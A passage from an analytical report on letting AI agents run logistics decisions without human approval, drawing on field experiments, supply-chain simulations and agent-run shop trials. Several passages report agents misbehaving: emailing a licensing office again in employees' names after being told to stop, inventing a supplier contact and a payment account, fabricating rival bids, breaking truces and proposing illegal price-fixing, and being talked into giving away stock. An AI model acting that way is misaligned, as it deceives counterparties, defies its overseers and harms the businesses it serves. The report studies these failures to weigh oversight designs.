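Whether that is too much depends on how much a bad diversion would cost and how often the supervisor would catch one. If a bad diversion would jam the second line as well and cost $20,000, the approval pays for itself once the supervisor catches a bad decision in more than 6% of cases. If it would cost only $2,000, the supervisor would have to catch one in more than 60% of cases, and nobody would be using an agent that was wrong that often.

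*Architecting the agentic supply chain*, by the supply chain software vendor Blue Yonder, presents the main advantage of a closed loop as agents acting directly instead of recommending actions for a person to review. It puts the yearly cost of empty shelves and surplus stock at $1.7 trillion, but doesn't say how much of that comes from waiting for approval rather than from poor forecasts or late suppliers. The gains of around 20% in the MIT and Mecalux survey don't isolate the effect of removing approval either, because they cover both agents that act on their own and agents that ask first. Blue Yonder also recommends human approval for certain actions as a guardrail, so its case is for removing only some approvals.

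*Eluna* (2026) gives some evidence from a working warehouse, where one faulty station can back up the main conveyor and slow the whole building within minutes. A language-model agent reads the dashboards, follows the site's written procedures and works out what is wrong. It has produced 3,435 alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets from roughly 8,000 triggers. The developers report a 300% speedup in resolving problems, based on early feedback without a controlled comparison. People still have to act on the alerts and tickets, so the time saved probably comes from faster diagnosis, not from skipping an approval.

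For machines in motion, the case for speed has support independent of vendors. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), University of Michigan computer scientist Chai and philosopher Railton point out that a driverless vehicle must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, with no time to consult a person. They add that this autonomy reduces human control.

Most logistics decisions are far less urgent. If the same jam happens at ten in the morning, a 20-minute wait does almost no harm, because the line can catch up before the evening lorries leave. Even the yoghurt would have warmed only from 4.2 °C to 4.6 °C in another 20 minutes, still under its limit. But it would have passed that limit if the decision had waited for a planner who was asleep until six.

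A company can also shorten the wait and still require approval. If a dispatcher on call answers in two minutes, the jam holds up 100 parcels and the cost falls to $120. Delay is therefore a strong reason to let agents act without approval where nobody qualified can answer in time, as in a small depot at night, but a weak one where the company has organised its approvals badly.

### More decisions than people can review

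Ordinary stock software has placed routine orders by rule for decades, and no supermarket chain has planners approve every stock level. A chain that sells 10,000 products in 40 shops has 400,000 stock levels to check every day. At five seconds each, approving them would take 556 hours, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of about 70 planners.

AI extends the problem to decisions that people still make. Amazon is testing software called Full Facility Load Balancing, which flags warehouse workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider, says the software rechecks staffing about every three minutes. That is about 200 rechecks in a ten-hour shift for a manager who also has to run a department. The vendor Blue Yonder cites 25 billion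 AI predictions a day as proof that its approach works at scale, but it doesn't say how many of them led to an action without a person's involvement.

Approval can also become a formality when there are many decisions to review, whoever made them. At the fashion retailer Zalando, category managers propose changes to prices set by an algorithm, and pricing managers review the proposals. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* that the pricing managers accept or reject whole batches, which can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall discount suits the country's budget, but don't look at individual prices.

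People could review only the doubtful decisions, though, instead of all of them. Flowr, the supermarket system in which Bandara and colleagues ran their tests, takes this approach. According to *Flowr* (2026), its ordering agent flags a product for human review if confidence in the forecast is below 0.70, if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80, or if demand has jumped more than 40% above its four-week average. In one test, it flagged two products. This greatly reduces the work but may still leave a lot. If the chain with 400,000 stock levels flagged 1% of them, and each review took a minute, it would need eight planners. Orders that are wrong for reasons the thresholds don't measure would also go through without review.

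Another alternative is to review the rule that makes the decisions. In *Late Autumn* (2026), language-model agents rewrote parts of the software that plans robots' routes through a warehouse, for example by adding rules for congested corridors. The changes raised throughput by 22% to 60% in simulations of one planner and one family of sites, but nobody has yet run them on physical robots. People can read each change before the software goes into use, and an ordinary program then makes the thousands of routing decisions without the agent. The method shows that when there are too many decisions for people to review, a company can let an agent help write the rule and have a person approve it once, instead of giving the agent authority to make the decisions.

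### Do people make an algorithm's decisions worse?

Human approval is only useful if it improves on the algorithm's decision. Two business-school professors, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, tested this with an American car-parts retailer. The retailer's software used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to recommend removing slow-selling parts from particular shops. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations.

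For 12 months, and for more than 30,000 products, the retailer removed the parts against the buyers' wishes in a random selection of shops and let the buyers decide in the others. Kesavan and Kushwaha reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) that the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average.

The effect of the overrides varied widely between products. For parts new to the market, they raised profitability by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because most car parts are in the mature or declining stage. When a part is new, the software has no sales history to learn from, but a buyer can ask the manufacturer how it is selling to the dealers who do repairs under warranty. The evidence for the gain on new parts is also stronger than the evidence for the average loss, which is significant only at the lenient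 10% level in most of Kesavan and Kushwaha's robustness checks. The gain is significant at the 1% level in all of them.

Zalando found a similar split in two experiments on prices. Its managers could only lower the algorithm's price, and they set the same discount in every country. In the first experiment, which lasted 15 days and covered about 32,000 products, the company blocked the human price cuts that a forecast ranked in the worst half. Prices rose by 30%, sales fell by 65%, and profit rose by 237% (presumably from a low base, since these were heavily discounted goods). In the second, which lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products, it blocked all human price cuts, and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the cuts that the forecast ranked in the better half reduced profit. Huelden and colleagues conclude that a company should block only the weak interventions. Three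 of the four researchers work at Zalando, and discounts on clothes differ from logistics decisions. However, the experiments randomly varied whether human decisions took effect, which few studies have done.

Other research supports the claim that managers often override automated recommendations for poor reasons. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), another field experiment, found store managers postponing orders the system had recommended and rushing to place orders it had not. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites a field experiment in which an algorithm did better than human buyers at both avoiding empty shelves and managing stock levels.

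The evidence from warehouse packing is mixed. In the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, packers receive instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and how to fill it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this made packing slower. Sometimes they had information that the algorithm lacked and a better solution. At other times the instruction was too awkward to follow exactly, or they did not want to follow it.

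The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted which packages a worker would move to a larger box, and prescribed a larger box from the start. In a randomised trial, the share of targeted packages that workers switched to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time for targeted packages fell by 4.5%. The packers kept all their discretion, and the improvement came from fitting the algorithm's prescriptions to their expected decisions, so the result doesn't support full automation. The researchers wrote, in a passage that WashU Olin quotes, that AI should support decisions "while always empowering human judgment, oversight and discretion".

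All of these experiments used forecasting or optimising algorithms, and language models may leave people different mistakes to correct. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people in a classroom play an ordering game based on real sales data. A standard formula proposed each order. In some versions a language model could change the order, using what it knew about the product and the calendar, and in some a person then had the final say. The scores are a normalised measure of profit:

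| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula, then a person | 0.466 |
| Formula, then a language model | 0.482 |
| Formula, then a language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Formula, then a language model, then a person | 0.534 |

A person with the final say scored 11% higher than the language model alone. People usually stepped in when the model had missed something, such as an order lost on the way. Occasional guidance, which is closer to supervision than to approval, brought no improvement. The 11% gain is the best evidence here against letting the agent act alone, but the players handled one product at a time and had nothing else to do, unlike a planner with 4,000 flagged items. Other parts of the study used small, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model might leave people less to correct.

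Baek and colleagues also cite an older analysis of forecasts at four supply chain companies, in which small manual adjustments tended to make the forecasts worse and large ones tended to improve them. That fits the results on car parts. People usually have a reason for changing a number a lot, but may just be tinkering when they change it slightly.

Low average costs can also hide rare, expensive mistakes. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) replaced every player in the Beer Game, a 1960s classroom simulation of a supply chain, with a language-model agent. The agents could run the chain at lower cost than people, but their orders varied widely between runs. The paper calls a policy with low average costs and occasional wild orders unviable in practice. Further training made the agents much more reliable. Simpler algorithms have made such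 mistakes too. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall automatic pricing that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at a penny each, prices that almost any human reviewer would have rejected.

Internal Amazon documents obtained by Business Insider describe warehouse managers who ignored the staffing software's recommendations, asked engineers to switch it off, or found ways around it. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's report, quotes a planning document whose final goal for 2026 is to enforce the software's decisions. According to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, managers complained that the software took workers away after dips in volume that could end minutes later, and that it could not tell which workers suited which jobs. According to the internal documents, some sites also kept more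 staff than they needed and hid the hours. Amazon disputes the report's premise. It says the software is a pilot at a small number of American warehouses and that managers still make the final staffing decisions.

One of the documents argues that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless the algorithm has control. This is partly true, because when someone overrides a recommendation, nobody can see how it would have turned out. But that doesn't mean Amazon has to enforce the software everywhere, since the car-parts retailer measured its algorithm by following it in a random minority of shops.

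The experiments also measured profit, packing time and stock, but none measured injuries. A buyer's poor record on slow-selling brake pads is no evidence that a floor manager is wrong to keep a robot out of an aisle. The experiments don't justify taking away people's power to intervene either, because a company can let an agent act without approval and still allow people to stop it.

### Dangerous and unfilled work

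Qasar Younis heads Applied Intuition, which sells technology for autonomous trucks and mining vehicles. His World Economic Forum article, *Physical AI can help fix the teetering global supply chain*, cites a worldwide shortage of nearly four million truck drivers. His main example is Japan, where he reports that truck drivers account for nearly 35% of deaths from overwork. The government has capped their working hours at 3,300 a year, and the industry expects to have 36% fewer drivers by 2030. The truck maker Isuzu, a partner of Applied Intuition, aims to sell trucks by 2027 that drive themselves under set conditions.

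A self-driving truck spares a person long night drives, which are exhausting and dangerous, and it has to act without approval because there is no driver to approve its actions. This is a reason to give authority to the system that drives the truck, but not to an agent that decides which warehouse the truck should visit. Automating that decision doesn't spare anyone a drive, and a planner can approve it from a desk.

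Whether a shortage calls for machines depends partly on why workers are scarce. The New York Times found that, even before the pandemic, Amazon was losing about 3% of its hourly workers every week. That is roughly 150% a year, almost double the turnover in the retail and logistics industries. Some executives worried about running out of people to hire. According to a leaked internal memo described by Fortune (2022), each extra dollar on the minimum wage would add 7% to the pool of potential workers, while raising warehouse productivity by 25% through automation would only slightly delay the shortage. In this case, better pay and lower turnover seem at least as direct a remedy as robots.

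The injury figures are also less favourable than the safety argument suggests. Amazon uses far more warehouse robots than most companies, yet its warehouse workers were hurt more often and more severely than those at rivals such as Walmart, according to a report covered in The Star's *Amazon shifts policy on controversial worker monitoring system* (2021). The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American labour unions, has an interest in the result, but it based the report on data provided to the federal workplace safety agency.

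Amazon also differs from its rivals in pace and turnover, so the comparison doesn't show that robots cause injuries. The US Senate's HELP Committee, which oversees labour matters, investigated the company and described time limits for each task, daily tracking of workers, and discipline for those who move too slowly. A robot that brings shelves to a picker saves a long walk, but the company can then demand more picks an hour, so the picker bends and reaches more often. To separate the two effects, researchers would need injury rates from similar sites with and without robots, and from the same site before and after robots arrived. Until then, the safety argument is sound for jobs that a machine takes over completely, such as driving at night, but unproven where people still work beside machines at a pace that software sets.

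### Loops that are already closed

Much of a modern warehouse already runs without a person approving each action. A sorter reads a label and pushes the parcel down a chute. An automated storage system chooses a shelf and sends a crane to it. If someone steps through a light curtain, a safety circuit stops the machine without waiting for a supervisor, because a delay could lead to an injury. Anyone who objects to closed loops in principle would have to object to these systems too.

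The dispute is therefore over which loops to close and what kind of decision-maker to use. A sorter's record is weak evidence about an agent because an agent, unlike a sorter, has no short list of tested actions. For the jammed line, a company could write a fixed rule that diverts parcels if line 1 stops and line 2 has room. That would save the same $1,200 without a language model. An agent offers more than such a rule only when the right response is hard to write down in advance, and in those cases nobody has tested the agent's response.

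## What goes wrong when an agent acts on its own predictions?

A wrong forecast in an advisory system wastes some of a planner's time, but in a closed loop the agent acts on it and moves goods, which changes what the sensors report next and what other companies order. This can cause failures that forecasts alone would not, and trials since 2025 have produced many examples.

### Facts that are not in the data

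In *Why Your AI Agents Shouldn't Be Making Supply Chain Decisions*, Hazan (2025) imagines an agent that detects a spike in demand and orders 50,000 units. The spike came from a competitor's recall, so the extra customers will leave once the competitor's product is back on the shelves. The factory is also having quality problems, and next quarter the company will launch a new version that takes sales from the old one. Each of these facts was a reason to order less, but none of them was in the sales data. Hazan concludes that AI should inform such decisions and people should make them.

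Hazan works for Wiliot, which sells sensor tags that track goods, along with software that interprets their signals. His conclusion suits that business, because people who make the decisions need information. His argument still has force, because no sensor tag can detect a product launch that the board is still discussing.

Letting the agent read more documents may not fix this. *AI agents shouldn't run your supply chain*, a later TechRadar article by Wiliot's director of data products and AI, acknowledges that agents now search email threads and board presentations, but argues that they still miss what nobody has recorded, such as a delay the company tolerates during a delicate negotiation with the supplier. Suppliers and hauliers also keep their own data to themselves.

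People also lack context. The buyer who would otherwise place the order may not have heard about the recall, and few buyers attend board meetings. Extra information doesn't always solve the problem. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment in which people managed a simulated supply chain and some could see each other's stock. Sharing the data reduced the swings in their orders but did not remove them. More information can also make language models perform worse. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* reports that a five-week history of demand with an analysis of its volatility cut costs by 69% for an older model, GPT-4o mini. More advanced models did worse with this information than with the current week's demand alone.

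A better argument for people is that they often notice when a fact is missing, and ask. The car-parts buyers who beat the software on new parts could call the manufacturer. An agent can also send a message, but it first has to notice that a fact is missing. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run small businesses, put one called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. The company reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove (quoted in Willison, 2026). When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The staff all knew there was no stove, so a single question to them would have prevented the order.

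### Delay and over-reaction

An agent with all the relevant facts can still cause trouble if its orders take time to arrive. In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as they pass from shop to wholesaler to factory. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes people panicking, hoarding and over-reacting in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. But the effect also appears when everyone calmly follows a sensible formula.

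Take a shop that normally sells 100 cases of lemonade a day. It forecasts demand by averaging the last five days. Deliveries take two days, so it keeps enough stock on hand and on order to cover two days of forecast demand. One hot day, customers buy 150 cases. The average rises by 10 and the stock target by 20, so the shop orders 150 cases to replace what it sold and 20 more to reach the new target. Five days later the hot day drops out of the average, the target falls by 20, and the shop orders only 80. If the wholesaler treats the shop's orders as demand and uses the same formula, it swings further still:

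| | Normal day | Hot day | Five days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Shop orders | 100 | 170 | 80 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 198 | 44 |

In 2000, Chen and colleagues worked out how large this amplification must be at a minimum. Call the delivery delay L and the number of periods in the average p. Each period, the average changes by the newest demand minus the demand that drops out, divided by p. The shop multiplies that change by L and adds it to the order:

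order = (1 + L/p) × newest demand − (L/p) × demand p periods earlier

If demand in one period is independent of demand in another and always has the same variance, the variance of the orders follows from squaring the two factors and adding them:

order variance ÷ demand variance ≥ (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

This is a minimum because orders vary even more if the shop also adjusts its safety reserve to recent forecasting errors. For the lemonade, with L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. Averaging over ten days instead of five gives 1 + 0.4 + 0.08 = 1.48. The longer average makes orders steadier, but the shop takes longer to notice a lasting change in demand.

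The formula also shows how a faster loop can make things worse. Suppose an agent revises its forecast every hour from the last 10 hours of sales, while the lorry still takes 48 hours. Then L = 48 and p = 10, and the ratio is about 57. The exact number means little because real hourly sales follow a daily pattern, but a company that makes decisions faster and bases them on a shorter sales history, without speeding up its deliveries, should expect larger swings.

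### Language models in the Beer Game

Language-model agents don't necessarily follow this formula, so the size of their swings is a matter for experiment. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, four agents play the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each decides every week how much to order, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The researchers repeated the same 25-week game 30 times for each model, then gave one model further training on simulated supply chains:

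| Model | Average cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

In the untrained Qwen games, the retailer's orders were almost the same in every run, but the distributor's and the factory's varied widely, and the differences between runs grew from week to week. The researchers then held customer demand at 4 units a week for the whole game. The orders still varied, so the agents were creating their own swings as well as amplifying their customers' swings.

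How bad this is depends on how well people do the same task. The paper reports that GPT-5 mini cost 33% less than teams of students, and Qwen 77% less, which implies an average cost of roughly 5,900 to 6,900 for the students. The worst runs of GPT-5 mini and Llama cost more than that average, while Qwen's worst run cost less than half of it. A company choosing between these agents and people would have good reason to reject GPT-5 mini and Llama as unreliable, but not Qwen. All three are small or older models, and the game has only one product and no lorry breakdowns.

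### Forecasts that confirm themselves

An agent's actions also affect the data it later learns from. At an imaginary bakery, customers want 16 loaves one day and 24 the next, an average of 20. The agent stocks the average of the last two days' sales. It starts with 20 loaves and sells 16, then all 20, because the shelf is empty before the last four customers arrive. The average is now 18. With 18 loaves in stock each day, the bakery sells 16 and then 18, so the agent cuts the stock to 17, and eventually to 16.

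The agent now stocks too little bread for customers who want 8 loaves every second day, but the sales records don't show the shortage because they omit customers who leave without bread. The gap between the agent's forecast and actual sales shrinks from as much as 4 loaves to almost nothing, so an auditor who compared forecasts with confirmed sales would approve its performance.

The same thing can happen with hauliers and machines. If an agent stops booking a haulier after two late deliveries, it gets no evidence of whether the haulier has improved. If it replaces conveyor bearings early, breakdowns become rare, and a later version trained on those records may treat the replacements as unnecessary. Companies can reduce the problem by recording when shelves are empty and by sometimes stocking more than the forecast or giving the haulier another booking. Planners and fixed rules have the same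 problem, but a company can install an agent in every shop at once, so its errors can spread more widely.

### One model in many places

When depots make the same forecasting error, their errors add up instead of partly cancelling out as independent errors would. Suppose 40 depots order from one supplier, and each typically misjudges its needs by 50 pallets. If the errors are independent, the supplier typically faces a total error of √40 × 50, or about 316 pallets. If all 40 depots use the same model, and its forecast for a public holiday is off by 50 pallets in the same direction at every depot, the total error is 40 × 50 = 2,000 pallets.

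Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If five agents check a decision, and each is wrong 10% of the time independently of the others, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong as often as a single agent, 10% of the time. The Beer Game researchers tested something similar by asking the model for 10 answers, and then 100, for every order and using the most common one. The orders still varied widely between runs, and some were still extreme. The researchers attribute this to faults in the model's ordering policy, such as over-reacting to backlogs and ignoring goods in transit, which are repeated when the model is asked again.

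In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let an agent based on one of its Claude models, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius gave too many discounts, so for the second phase Anthropic added another agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic writes that the two agents shared many blind spots, which "makes sense, given that they’re the same underlying model".

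### Agents that belong to other companies

Using different models doesn't solve the problem if the agents react to each other. For example, three retailers' agents might all forecast a shortage of bottled water and order twice what their stores need, expecting the supplier to ration. The supplier's agent treats the doubled orders as real demand and raises the price, which the retailers' agents then treat as confirmation of a shortage. Each agent has followed its own rules, and no company's audit log records the full sequence of events.

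In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of failures like this, which no single organisation's controls can address. They distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Freight can involve all three. A retailer might control the agents in its own warehouse, book lorries on a platform with common rules, and accept an emailed quote from an unknown haulier's agent.

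Separate companies may struggle to solve this alone. In the Beer Game, the training that made Qwen more reliable used experience from all four levels of the chain. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each level on that level's own costs, orders became only slightly steadier, and some were still extreme. Real retailers and factories seldom show each other their costs, so they would usually be limited to this less effective training.

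Many supply chains will also combine agents with older software. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) tests a similar mix in the Beer Game, where a language model plays one role and the other players follow fixed equations. This should make it easier to tell whether the agent started a swing in orders or passed it on.

### How a false event becomes a real action

An event can be false because a sensor failed, somebody forged it, or the model hallucinated it. If the warm readings from the yoghurt trailer had been false, the agent would still have chosen the cold store. The policy software would still have allowed the diversion, because it can't check whether the reason for a permitted action is true. Every step after the first would have worked as designed, and a lorry of cold yoghurt would have gone to the wrong place.

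The reverse error is harder to find. If a faulty sensor reports 3 °C all night while the load warms up, the software registers no event, so the agent makes no decision and there is no decision record to audit.

A forger without an agent's passwords may still be able to manipulate it by influencing something it believes, such as a message, a document or a reading. Staff at Anthropic did this to Claudius for fun. During a vote on a name for the manager agent, one of them claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name. Anthropic reports that Claudius believed the claim, then confused the name with the job and announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to reverse the appointment. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters testing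 a similar machine talked its agent into giving away its entire stock.

In the first phase, Claudius also made things up unprompted. Anthropic reports that Claudius claimed to remember a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. Testing the sensors would not have caught either error, so a company also has to check an agent's notes before the agent acts on them.

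Separate sources of information help against all three kinds of false event. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) recall in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that in 1980 American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues cite this as a reason to keep people in control, but it is at least as good a reason to have a second warning system, because even alert officers would have had nothing to compare without one.

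### Shops run by agents

Project Vend is a useful test of how agents handle stock, suppliers and customers over a long period. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a shop for about a month. It decided what to sell, set prices and chatted with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge and acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. When a customer pointed out that nearly everyone qualified for its employee discount, it announced it would abolish discount codes, but brought them back within days.

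For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, and a display of what each item had cost, and required it to research prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic credits the fixed procedures with much of the improvement and thinks the manager agent may have made things worse.

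These results don't show that an agent can buy goods unsupervised. Anthropic never let Claudius make payments, so it always had to check with a person before a purchase. The company also says all its agents still needed a great deal of human support. In one case, Claudius and its manager were about to agree to a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that an American law from 1958 forbids such deals.

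Futurism reports that an agent at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a full-size shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). In each of these businesses, a lead agent delegates procurement, customer messages and logistics to other agents, and people do the physical work (Fortune, 2026).

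Luna's mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish account of the experiment. The agent also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale in the shop. By late April the business had lost $13,000, according to *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star. In September, Slashdot relayed the news site SFGATE's account of a visit, under a headline that said the shop had no customers and was still losing money fast.

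New shops often lose money, and Andon Labs did not run a second one under a human manager with the same budget and rent, so the losses are weak evidence about whether Luna is worse than a person. The rota is clearer evidence, since a shop that stays shut when it is supposed to open has failed at something basic. Odd orders aren't confined to one company's models. At the café in Stockholm, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, and that agent runs on Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

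### Higher scores and worse conduct

Simulations allow fairer comparisons because every model faces the same conditions. In Vending-Bench 2, another Andon Labs test, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year. It must handle dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

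Scores have risen quickly. Early in 2026, BusinessDay reported $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but describes that run as a competition between models, so the scores may not be fully comparable. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a good strategy could make about $63,000, though this figure doesn't come from people taking the same test. Opus 5 made roughly 18% of that amount.

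Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, in which several models run rival businesses and compete to make the most money. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented rival bids when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could be illegal, then proposed similar arrangements anyway. In six runs, it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, so ignoring complaints wasn't necessary to win.

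The set-up encouraged some of this. The agents had one goal, profit, and complaints to the simulated management produced an automatic reply and no action. A model might also behave differently in a live business, although nobody has established that models reliably distinguish simulations from real businesses. For logistics, the invented bids matter most. If a purchasing agent tells a supplier's agent about a cheaper offer that doesn't exist, the supplier's agent may respond to this false event by cutting its price or giving the production slot to someone else.

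### Robots and warehouse fires

In all of these trials, people did the physical work. In Andon Labs' *Butter-Bench* (2025), language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through household tasks such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most to plan multi-stage movements and to understand what the people around them needed. Other software handled fine motor control, so the failures came from the kind of decision an agent would make in a warehouse. The test is a year old, and current models may do considerably better.

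Serious accidents in automated warehouses predate these agents. In February 2019, a fire destroyed much of the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Andover. The company traced it to an electrical fault in a battery charging unit. In July 2021, robots collided on the storage grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and the collision started a fire.

Language-model agents played no part in either fire, since nobody was using them to run warehouses at the time. The Andover fire had an electrical cause, and no AI decision was to blame. It is less clear whether software contributed to the collision at Erith, where conventional software directs the robots on the grid, because either a routing error or a mechanical fault can make robots collide. Ocado said the collision caused the fire and did not blame AI. An agent that sends work to such a grid would add its own mistakes to the existing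 hazards, and where goods are densely stacked, a small fault can destroy far more than the load involved.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues think nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, even with better checks. They sort AI systems into five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between two branches of the program; at the third, it selects tools; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it beyond the limits developers have set.

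Each higher level of autonomy transfers more control from people to the system. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this gives the model's errors more ways to spread, and that an agent free to run any code could override the restrictions on it. They see many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit, so they prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. To reach these conclusions, they collected claims about agents from research, marketing, surveys and news, and assessed how autonomy affects values such as safety and privacy. They did not compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy.

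By the paper's definition, the agent that diverted the yoghurt is one level below full autonomy, even though nobody approves its diversions, because it chooses among tools that developers gave it. A logistics company could accept the paper's conclusion and still run closed loops. It could also use agents to rewrite the software that plans robots' routes, as in *Late Autumn*, provided people approve each change before the software runs.

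The levels are also a poor guide to physical danger. An agent that can only start a crane could kill someone, yet it ranks much lower than an agent that writes and runs code on an isolated computer, which is at the top of the scale but can hardly hurt anyone.

Even so, part of the argument applies to agents with narrow authority. Mitchell and colleagues point out that actions which seem safe one at a time can combine to cause harm. For example, forty permitted pallet moves could together block a fire exit. Narrow authority is also useful only if the agent stays within it.

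Mona and Claudius both overstepped their authority. Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. When the company told it to stop, it emailed the department again in a colleague's name. Claudius, after a report of shoplifting, tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Nothing came of the offer because Claudius had no means of paying anyone, whereas Mona had a working email account and only an instruction to keep it from contacting the department.

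## Does human approval make the loop safer?

Andon Labs told its café agent, Mona, not to email the licensing department again, but it did. If each email had needed a person's approval, someone could have refused the second one. Approval is the most familiar safeguard for AI agents, and EU law requires some form of human oversight for high-risk AI systems. But approval makes a loop safer only if the approver can recognise a bad decision and still checks carefully after hundreds of good ones.

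### What approval and supervision demand

Approval and supervision differ most in what happens if the person does nothing. If the person is away, an action that needs approval is delayed, whereas a supervised action goes ahead even if it is a mistake. Approval loses this advantage if a tired reviewer clicks "yes" without reading.

| | Approval | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes for each action, before it starts | Long periods of watching, then seconds or minutes to react |
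| Information | The facts behind one proposal, including any the agent missed | The state of the whole operation, and how it normally looks |
| Attention | Repeated judgement of cases that are nearly all correct | Alertness while almost nothing happens |
| Power to stop the action | Refusing is enough | A control that works before the action does harm |

A person could realistically have supervised the yoghurt trailer. A night planner who saw the diversion at 02:18 would have had a little over half an hour to phone the driver before the trailer reached the cold store. Someone watching a robot turn into an occupied aisle may have two seconds to stop it.

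Companies can combine the two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this in Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back to a person, who may change the details before it runs, a step that takes more thought than clicking "yes".

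### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a warehouse network makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a proper review takes 3 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 500 hours, or about 71 people working 7 hours each. If software escalates only the most doubtful 5%, the reviews take 25 hours, or about 4 people. But four people are enough only if the cases arrive steadily. If half the escalations arrive in the two hours before the evening lorries leave, the company needs seven people during those hours.

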